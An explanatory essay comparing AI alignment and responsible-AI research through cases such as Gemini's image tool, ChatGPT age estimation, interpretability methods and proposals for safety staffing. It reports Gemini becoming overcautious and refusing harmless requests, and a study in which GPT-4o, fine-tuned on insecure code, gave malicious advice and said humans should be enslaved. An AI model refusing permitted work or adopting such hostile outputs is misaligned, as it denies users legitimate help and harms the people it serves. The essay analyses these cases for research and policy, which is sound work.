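In February 2024, Google gave its Gemini chatbot a feature for creating pictures of people, then paused the feature about three weeks later. Gizmodo (2024) reported that Gemini had produced pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and apparently would not create images of white people. Critics, including Elon Musk, called the company "woke" (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*).

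Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google had adjusted the feature to avoid violent or sexual images and pictures of real people, which had been problems with earlier image generators. Google had also adjusted the feature to show a range of people, because its users came from all over the world. He wrote that somebody who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. The fairness aim and the product aim were therefore much the same.

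He gave two reasons for the failure. The adjustment for variety did not allow for requests where variety was clearly wrong, and the model gradually became far more cautious than Google intended, refusing harmless requests that it mistook for sensitive ones. The first problem is easy to see if we apply a simple rule, "always vary the people", to different requests:

| Request | What the user should get | Result of the rule |
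|---|---|---|
| Football players | A range of people | Right |
| A white veterinarian with a dog | A white veterinarian | Wrong |
| German soldiers in 1943 | A historically accurate picture | Wrong |

This rule would score perfectly on a test that measured only how varied the pictures were, just as a model that refused every request would score perfectly on one that counted only harmful pictures. Google also needed to test for accuracy and unnecessary refusals. Raghavan promised "extensive testing" before the feature returned, but did not describe what tests Google had run before the launch.

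He also didn't identify which teams made the adjustments or approved the release. Responsible-AI staff may have asked for more variety, warned that the method was too crude, or never had a chance to comment. This evidence doesn't justify blaming them or assuming that the product team ignored them.

Better coordination would probably have prevented Google's worst pictures, because accuracy and fairness did not really conflict in them. Showing Black people as Nazi soldiers makes a picture less accurate without making it fairer to anyone. A historian, a fairness researcher or an ordinary tester who asked for a Viking could have found the fault within minutes. Google did too little double-checking, at least of the requests that caused the trouble.

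### Protecting teenagers and protecting privacy

Age checks in ChatGPT present a harder conflict, because protecting teenagers requires information about adult users too. OpenAI announced in September 2025 that it would estimate users' ages, a month after Adam Raine's parents sued the company. It wrote in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) that it put teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom when these principles conflicted. It began using the system in January 2026.

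OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) explains that teenagers who gave their real age already received extra protection from sensitive material. The new system was meant to find those who hadn't done so, and to let the company "treat adults like adults". The second aim was a product one, since OpenAI could offer adults more if it was better at recognising them.

The system estimates a user's age from account signals. According to OpenAI's help page, the estimate can change, so an adult who has been using the ordinary version may be moved to the one for teenagers. Adults can correct this through another company, Persona, which may ask for an official identity document or a video selfie. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that the system had wrongly classified some adults, who objected to providing more personal details to prove it wrong. OpenAI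 had warned in 2025 that "in some cases or countries we may also ask for ID", as quoted in NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache*.

Proton, which sells privacy products, objects that people may have to give sensitive information to an outside company to regain full access. It argues this is hard to justify while OpenAI has not shown that its age estimates, content restrictions or alerts to parents work reliably on a large scale. Teenagers have also found ways around age checks on other services. Proton worries that people will come to accept identity checks as a normal part of using a chatbot. OpenAI replies that it never receives the selfie or document and that Persona deletes them within seven days.

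The accuracy of the age estimates is very important. Suppose a service has 900 adults and 100 teenagers. Its system correctly flags 80 of the teenagers, but also flags 45 of the adults (5%). More than a third of the 125 people flagged are adults, who must accept a restricted service or prove their age. If the company required stronger evidence before flagging anyone, it might flag only nine adults, but find only 60 teenagers. Better technology could improve both figures, but someone must still decide how many adults to inconvenience for each additional teenager it identifies.

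Privacy specialists can ease this trade-off. If OpenAI's description is correct, OpenAI learns from Persona whether someone is an adult without seeing the document, and quick deletion limits what a later breach could reveal. But someone still has to examine the document, and the system has to keep examining accounts. A single regulator may want both more protection and less data collection, as Italy's data-protection authority did when it acted against ChatGPT in 2023.

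Coordination could therefore reduce this conflict but not remove it. An outside test of the age estimates would be a useful double-check, since OpenAI and Proton both have a commercial interest in the result. If OpenAI published how many teenagers the system misses and how many adults have to show a document, the two sides could at least base their arguments on the same numbers.

### Two communities that look inside models

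Alignment and responsible-AI researchers explain a model's answers for different reasons, but both need to know which parts of the model caused those answers, so they can use many of the same methods.

The groups did not always know about each other's methods. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes two communities studying language models. Academics in language technology had published on the subject since at least 2016, and some of them studied bias. The other community formed around "mechanistic interpretability", a term Chris Olah introduced in 2020 for work that reverse-engineers a model. Many of its members joined from outside the field because they worried about catastrophic risk. Like other alignment researchers, they mostly shared their work informally, at least until mid-2023, so many academics never saw it. Some members opposed formal publication because they feared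 it would speed up dangerous AI.

One method the groups shared began with research on gender bias. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) gave GPT-2 the words "The nurse said that" and measured the probability of the next word. It was 3.1% for "he" and 22.4% for "she", a ratio of about 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of about 13.1. To find out which parts of the model were responsible, they kept "nurse" but gave one internal component the value it would have had for "man". If the ratio rose, that component carried some of the bias. They found that relatively few components accounted for much of the effect.

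Alignment researchers call this kind of experiment "activation patching". In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in mechanistic interpretability, attributed it to a paper published that year. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that two teams had already applied it to neural networks in 2020. One of those teams, Vig and colleagues, used it to study gender bias. Five years later, Sun and colleagues used it to study racial bias and how Llama represents race, without citing Vig and colleagues.

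This is good evidence that people lost track of where the method came from, but not that anyone wasted much time. Nanda's readers could still learn the method from the guide, even though it gave the wrong credit. Saphra and Wiegreffe also quote academics who complained that the newer community was reinventing older tools and overlooking improved versions of them. The complaints may well be justified, but they came from people with a stake in who gets the credit, and nobody has measured how many months of work went into the repetition.

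A second example is a test that alignment researchers were slow to apply widely. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) examined methods that highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly influenced a model's decision. The team included Moritz Hardt, who had helped organise the 2014 fairness workshop. They produced explanations for a trained model, then replaced what it had learned with random numbers and produced them again. An explanation that stays the same can't be about anything the model learned. Two popular methods failed. Their pictures looked convincing mainly because they traced the outlines of objects, which a program can do without any information about the model.

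Olah had introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" partly to distinguish his work from such methods, about which researchers were increasingly sceptical. But his community's newer tools could have the same weakness. From 2023, many alignment researchers used sparse autoencoders, which try to break a model's internal activity into recognisable features, such as one for legal terms. If *x* is the activity, the autoencoder looks for a sum

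*x* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + …,

where each *d* represents a feature and each *z* measures how strongly it is present. Most of the *z* values should be zero, because only a few features matter at any moment. Researchers then have another AI model describe each feature and score how well its description predicts when the feature appears.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the 2018 idea to these scores. They trained autoencoders on ordinary language models and on versions filled with random numbers. In many cases the scores were similar, even though the random models had learned nothing. Researchers at Anthropic had made a similar comparison in 2023, and the scores had clearly separated the trained model from the random one. But they had used a very small, single-layer model, and Heap and colleagues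 found that the difference shrank as models grew.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the model. Partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for how understandable their features were, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and were about as useful for editing a model's knowledge (0.73 and 0.72). A separate experiment used artificial data made from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version, three of the four autoencoder designs found only 7% to 9% of the features, although they reproduced the data fairly well.

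These results show that researchers can't rely on the usual scores to tell whether a sparse autoencoder has found something the model learned. Academics had met the same problem in language models by 2019, when some tools for finding grammar in a model appeared to find more of it in random data. The results don't make sparse autoencoders useless, since Heap and colleagues also found that features from trained models became more abstract in later layers, while those from random models mostly responded to single words.

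Coordination would have helped, because a routine comparison with random models could have revealed the weakness before so many researchers came to depend on the scores. The later experiments were useful double-checking, since Heap and colleagues overturned a reassuring result and Korznikov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by another route. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field published in November 2026, describes the two communities as increasingly converging and traces current methods to research from well before 2020. Korznikov and colleagues offer their partly random autoencoders as a standard comparison, so that teams with new designs can check early whether their scores are meaningful.

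## Should the division be kept, bridged or ended?

Most people who write about the division accept that some specialists will keep working separately. They disagree about who should look for harms that involve both fields, and about how much research can achieve while AI companies decide for themselves which risks are acceptable.

Some want to keep the two research fields apart, and others want to bridge them on shared problems. Others treat safety as "sociotechnical", meaning that it depends on people and institutions as well as machines. Critics of alignment think it puts too much emphasis on the model, and a 2026 proposal would put safety staff in every organisation that uses AI. These positions are partly compatible because they would change different things:

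| Position | Task | Authority | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the fields separate | Each field tests for its own harms | No change | No change |
| Bridge them on shared problems | Joint teams test for harms that involve both fields | Mixed panels judge research; no change inside companies | No change |
| Treat safety as sociotechnical | Developers, product builders and outside bodies test different things | Test results can delay or stop a release | Named teams, separate from the model's builders, answer for the tests |
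| Reject the focus on alignment | Investigators trace failures to people's decisions | Public bodies set rules for training | Secretive developers must show that their model did not cause a reported harm |
| Put safety staff wherever AI is used | Each organisation tests its own uses | A named person can halt a system | The organisation using the AI answers for it |

### Keep the fields separate

Amodei and colleagues took roughly this approach in 2016, when they called work on fairness and privacy urgent but left it to others. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour bridging but give good reasons for separation. Two communities that work independently can pursue different ideas, and a forced merger might dilute both. Separate communities are also less likely to overlook the same things. Hofmann and colleagues, for example, used a method from sociolinguistics to find a prejudice that tests for open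 racism could not reveal.

Staying out of the quarrel also has practical benefits. Researchers can concentrate on specific technical goals and may protect their funding from political disputes. Groups that disagree deeply can still form a coalition and ask regulators for the same rule.

The main objection to the division is that problems between the fields go unexamined, including some that the fields cause for each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research in which methods for reducing toxic speech also biased models against marginalised groups. A team that measured only toxicity would have seen an improvement. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also cite a mathematical proof that making a model both private and robust is harder than achieving either alone. Two teams could therefore each solve their own problem without finding a solution that works for both.

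If joint teams regularly found serious faults in products that both fields had already approved, that would be evidence against keeping the fields separate. The dialect prejudice is ambiguous evidence because researchers outside alignment found it without a merger, but only after companies had released the models.

### Bridge them on shared problems

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish between bridging communities, worldviews and problems, and argue only for bridging problems. The communities have different priorities and funders, and merging them could reduce the variety of ideas. Some disagreements between worldviews are about values, and a healthy field should preserve those disagreements. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have not shown that a merger would fail, since they say sociologists and anthropologists would need to study whether the communities could merge.

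A shared problem lets people collaborate without agreeing on everything. A researcher who fears human extinction and one who considers it a distraction may both want to know whether a safety filter blocks harmless messages in a dialect. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest five areas for such work:

- what tests of an AI system can and can't establish
- how safeguards from the two fields interfere with each other
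- how to limit misuse of openly available models without giving a few companies too much power
- whether AI systems that are safe individually can be dangerous together
- how public oversight can work while companies and countries race to build AI

Among the papers that bridge the two fields, 13 of the 38 from safety discussed public oversight, compared with one of the 21 from ethics, even though the subject might seem a more natural one for ethics researchers. These samples are small, but they suggest that each field could supply something the other's papers lack.

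Roytburg and Miller's more practical proposals in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* include combining the two fields' methods, such as by using interpretability tools to audit models for bias. Vig and colleagues' 2020 study of gender bias in GPT-2 is an early example. They also want conference tracks and workshops that require technical and social scientists to write papers together and that use reviewers from both fields. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI already holds a joint conference, but they point out that its call for papers still puts safety and ethics in separate tracks. The mixed reviewers are probably the more useful part of this proposal, because a required co-author may contribute little to the paper.

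Their remaining proposal is a shared benchmark. It might require a model to resist "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to get around its safety training, while also treating different groups fairly. The benchmark would have to test such properties together, because separate scores for sycophancy and fairness would miss some failures. For example, if the bank's assistant approved 10 of 100 bad investment plans in the standard language but 30 of the same plans in the dialect, only a combined test would reveal the difference.

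Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they did not study funding, lobbying or competition between countries, which may be the main causes of the conflict. They also set aside goals that might be incompatible, and accept that confrontation could be better where cooperation would weaken regulation. These limits matter because many responsible-AI staff already know about problems they lack the power to fix. A joint research team would find more problems without giving them that power.

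A fair trial would give joint and separate teams the same time and money to examine the same products. If the joint teams found no more faults involving both fields than the separate teams did, the case for bridging would be much weaker.

### Treat safety as sociotechnical from the start

In 2023 the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, argued in *Science* against a narrowly technical approach to AI safety. Lazar describes their alternative as studying AI's risks within the wider social systems that AI is part of (*Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*). At a Stanford workshop that November, Lazar said that setting goals such as "safety" requires understanding incentives and power as well as technology (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*).

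Some alignment researchers agree. In his talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, David Krueger explains why partial success at alignment could be dangerous. A company has little reason to release a system that ignores every instruction, but a somewhat better-aligned system could be useful enough to sell while still being untrustworthy. Krueger imagines a system that would earn its owner a billion dollars but has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. With about eight billion people alive, that amounts to an average of 8,000 deaths, yet the owner would keep the profit and bear almost none of the risk. Krueger and Victoria Krakovna of the Future of Life Institute also co-wrote *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2025).

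At the Stanford workshop, Dylan Hadfield-Menell used a formal result from alignment research to argue for involving more people in AI development. Simon Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had proved that, under certain assumptions, a system that maximises an incomplete measure of what a person wants eventually makes things arbitrarily bad for that person, because it keeps taking resources from whatever the measure omits. Hadfield-Menell then replaced the one person who wants several things with several people who each want one thing. The same mathematics implies that anyone whose wish the measure omits will end up worse off than before, rather than just missing out on the benefits.

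Suppose a bank judges its assistant only on speed and on the quality of its advice in the standard language. Its engineers can keep improving the score by taking time away from the dialect. However, the result assumes that the things people want are independent, and members of the audience objected that they may not be. If better advice in the standard language also improves advice in the dialect, dialect speakers may benefit even though nobody measures their results.

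In one attempt to involve more people, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans, chosen to represent the population, to vote on rules for a language model and propose their own. They trained one model on the rules with enough support and another on rules written by Anthropic's researchers. Valenzuela and Harding report that the models performed equally well, and that the one trained on the public's rules was slightly less biased on a standard test. But some people at the workshop worried that keeping only popular rules would favour the majority and might not help speakers of a minority dialect.

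### Testing the model, its use and its wider effects

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, turned this approach into a scheme for testing and assigned the tests to different organisations. All of them worked at Google DeepMind. They took the idea from safety engineering, where engineers examine how a system's parts and users interact as well as each part by itself. Their scheme has three layers, illustrated here with false information:

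| Layer | What testers examine | Example | Best placed to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model, its training data and its filters | How often does the model produce false statements? | The model's developer |
| Human interaction | People using the system for a particular purpose | Do readers believe the false statements? | The company that builds the application |
| Systemic impact | Society, the economy and the natural environment | Do people lose trust in accurate news? | Governments, civic groups and other outside bodies |

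Testers can examine the capability layer with fixed sets of questions or with red-teaming. Studying human interaction requires experiments or observation in places such as hospitals, sometimes over months, because dependence may develop slowly. To assess systemic impact, researchers might study employment figures or data centres' water use. Some effects are too small to detect in one user but matter across a population.

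Testers can work on all three layers at once. For example, a government can estimate economic effects before a release by studying similar technologies. No organisation has sole responsibility for a layer. Outside auditors should also test capabilities, and an application builder may hold usage data that reveals effects on society. Barrett and colleagues' guidance likewise assigns safety tasks to whoever can do them best, but Weidinger and colleagues pay more attention to effects that no single company can see.

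For the bank's assistant, the developer would test whether the model approves more bad plans when customers use the dialect. The bank would study whether customers act on this approval. A regulator or consumer group could then check across many banks whether dialect speakers were losing more of their savings.

Test results also need to affect release decisions. Weidinger and colleagues want decision-makers to receive them early enough to delay or stop a release. Under their proposal, well-staffed teams separate from the model's builders would be responsible for the tests, and evaluators would keep some tests secret from developers. OpenAI's research on emotional reliance covered human interaction, but it had no formal role in the decision to release the flattering update in April 2025.

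DeepMind's researchers collected existing safety tests of generative AI in October 2023. Of these, 85.6% examined capabilities, 9.1% human interaction and only 5.3% systemic impact (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023, *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*). The collection was probably incomplete, and the figures count types of test, not how often companies ran them.

It is unclear whether any AI developer or regulator has adopted the whole scheme. Academics have used it, for example in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), which adopts the three layers as a framework for research on why people label the same text differently. CREST's *The growing importance of AI evaluation in addressing security risks* recommends that people who work on security take a similar approach. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes three layers of evidence that partly resemble the scheme.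 It also describes a workplace study that shows why these layers matter. Capability scores might have led an organisation to expect that AI would save time, but observing employees showed that it gave them extra work.

Companies' public reporting also falls well short of the scheme. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) cites earlier findings that reporting on bias and privacy was fragmented and that developers often did not report environmental impacts.

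One objection is that "sociotechnical" may be too vague to guide anyone's work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find it unclear what sociotechnical AI safety means in practice or how it differs from other safety research. The three layers resolve this fairly well for testing, but effects on society remain difficult to measure. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that such effects can have many causes and that no set of tests will find every harm. Sharing responsibility for every layer could also encourage each organisation to wait for another to act. The scheme would be hard to justify if capability tests predicted harm so well that studying users and society almost never changed a decision.

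### Reject the focus on alignment

In a 2024 paper, Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres object to the goal that much alignment research serves, which is to build a system that can do almost anything. They argue that engineers can't properly test such a system, and that researchers should build systems for defined tasks instead. According to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's summary, Gebru and Torres also argue that attention to future existential threats obscures the harm existing systems do. The point about testing is especially strong because a general model has so many possible uses. But companies already sell such models, so somebody has to study their dangers even if building them was a mistake.

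In *Reframing AI safety as a neverending institutional challenge*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers, Casper says people often mistakenly equate alignment with safety. Casper adds that the mistake suits AI companies, because the alignment they say will prevent a catastrophe could also earn them trillions of dollars.

*The Conscience Fallacy* argues that a model's judgement comes from people, mainly through the training data, their rankings of its answers and the principles they write for it. People also set the thresholds that determine which safeguards a model gets. A model that "goes rogue" has therefore broken a limit that people set, in a situation they did not foresee. A company that blames the model may add a filter without asking who chose the data or approved the release.

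*The Conscience Fallacy* then distinguishes safety from security. An international standard defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, judged by society's current values. Under the frontier safety frameworks, the developer decides which risks matter and whether its own protections are good enough. The essay calls this security because it enforces limits the developer has set. A company could follow its framework perfectly even though the combination of its product, users and connected tools remained dangerous.

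The proposed remedies would give public bodies much more authority. These bodies would set rules for training data and use records of computing power to detect large training runs. Companies would have to follow published principles themselves, as well as training their models to follow some. Universities, governments and industry would study AI in limited settings before companies used it more widely. A developer that kept its methods secret would have to show that its model had not caused a reported harm. This would help people who can't obtain a company's records, but it could be unfair when a harm has several causes. In the lawsuits over chatbots and suicide, for example, even an innocent company might be unable to prove that its chatbot was not the cause.

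Alignment researchers can reply that some dangerous behaviour must be dealt with in the model itself. *The Conscience Fallacy* includes an example that supports them. After researchers trained GPT-4o on a narrow set of insecure computer code, it began giving malicious advice on unrelated subjects and saying that humans should be enslaved. The essay uses this to argue for controls on data, but the code contained no such advice, so the researchers had to test the trained model to discover the problem. Likewise, a court can punish a company after its model attacks another company's computers, but it can't interrupt the attack.

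*The Conscience Fallacy* accepts that safeguards in the model are necessary and disputes only that they are sufficient. It leaves open how well they work. The remaining disagreement is therefore mostly about who sets the limits and who must answer when they fail. The case for putting institutions first would be weaker if companies with clear accountability and strong outside oversight had a series of serious failures that only changes to the model stopped.

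### Put safety staff wherever AI is used

*Why AI safety should live wherever AI is deployed*, a 2026 essay by a cybersecurity specialist, criticises the belief that safety specialists should mostly work at the laboratories that build advanced models, which it calls the "factory-gate fallacy". It argues that organisations using AI need their own safety staff because the developer can't see their customers, data or working habits. Those habits may also become less safe under commercial pressure without anyone intending it. Airlines have their own safety staff, although other companies build the aircraft. Since 2011, US regulators have also expected banks to check the mathematical models they use, including those bought from other companies.

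The staff would depend on how many people a system affects each week:

| People affected per week | Minimum staffing |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 | One part-time person who can halt the system |
| 1,000 to 1 million | A named team with full-time staff |
| More than 1 million | Independent groups to own, check and audit the system |

An earlier version, *Why AI safety has to live wherever AI is deployed*, describes the job at a bank. A specialist outside the team that built the system would check its credit decisions and customer assistants, watch for changes in their behaviour and have the authority to stop them. Many responsible-AI staff in the interview studies lacked that authority and had to persuade a product manager. But a part-time safety officer at a small company may answer to the person who wants to launch the product, which could make the power to halt it hard to use.

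The essay's evidence is weaker than its analogies. It cites a survey of 2,527 business decision-makers, in which 74% of organisations using AI agents to communicate with customers had shut them down or withdrawn a version. Among those with the most developed AI governance, the figure was 81%. According to the essay, these organisations were better at noticing failures. But they may also have used riskier agents, or their governance may have failed to prevent the problems. The survey doesn't show which of these explanations is right.

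It is also unclear whether enough people are qualified. *Why AI safety should live wherever AI is deployed* argues that the real shortage is of paid positions, partly because MATS, a well-known training programme, accepts only 4% to 7% of applicants. That acceptance rate shows that many people want to do the work, but not that the rejected applicants could do it well. The essay also notes that companies often have 1 to 1.5 cybersecurity specialists per 100 employees, with disappointing results, and predicts that AI safety will require at least as many people. At that ratio, a bank with 5,000 employees would need 50 to 75 AI safety specialists.

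Local staff would not be enough for the most severe risks either. The essay concedes that laboratories must prevent their models from helping people carry out mass-casualty attacks, because no bank or hospital could undo the damage. It also accepts that some specialists, such as those who study a model's inner workings, can often do more at a laboratory.

Outside auditors could test the proposal by comparing similar organisations with and without such staff, measuring harm to customers rather than counting withdrawn systems. If customers fared equally badly in both groups, the staff would not be making the products safer. Even effective staff would depend on the developer to retrain a faulty model.
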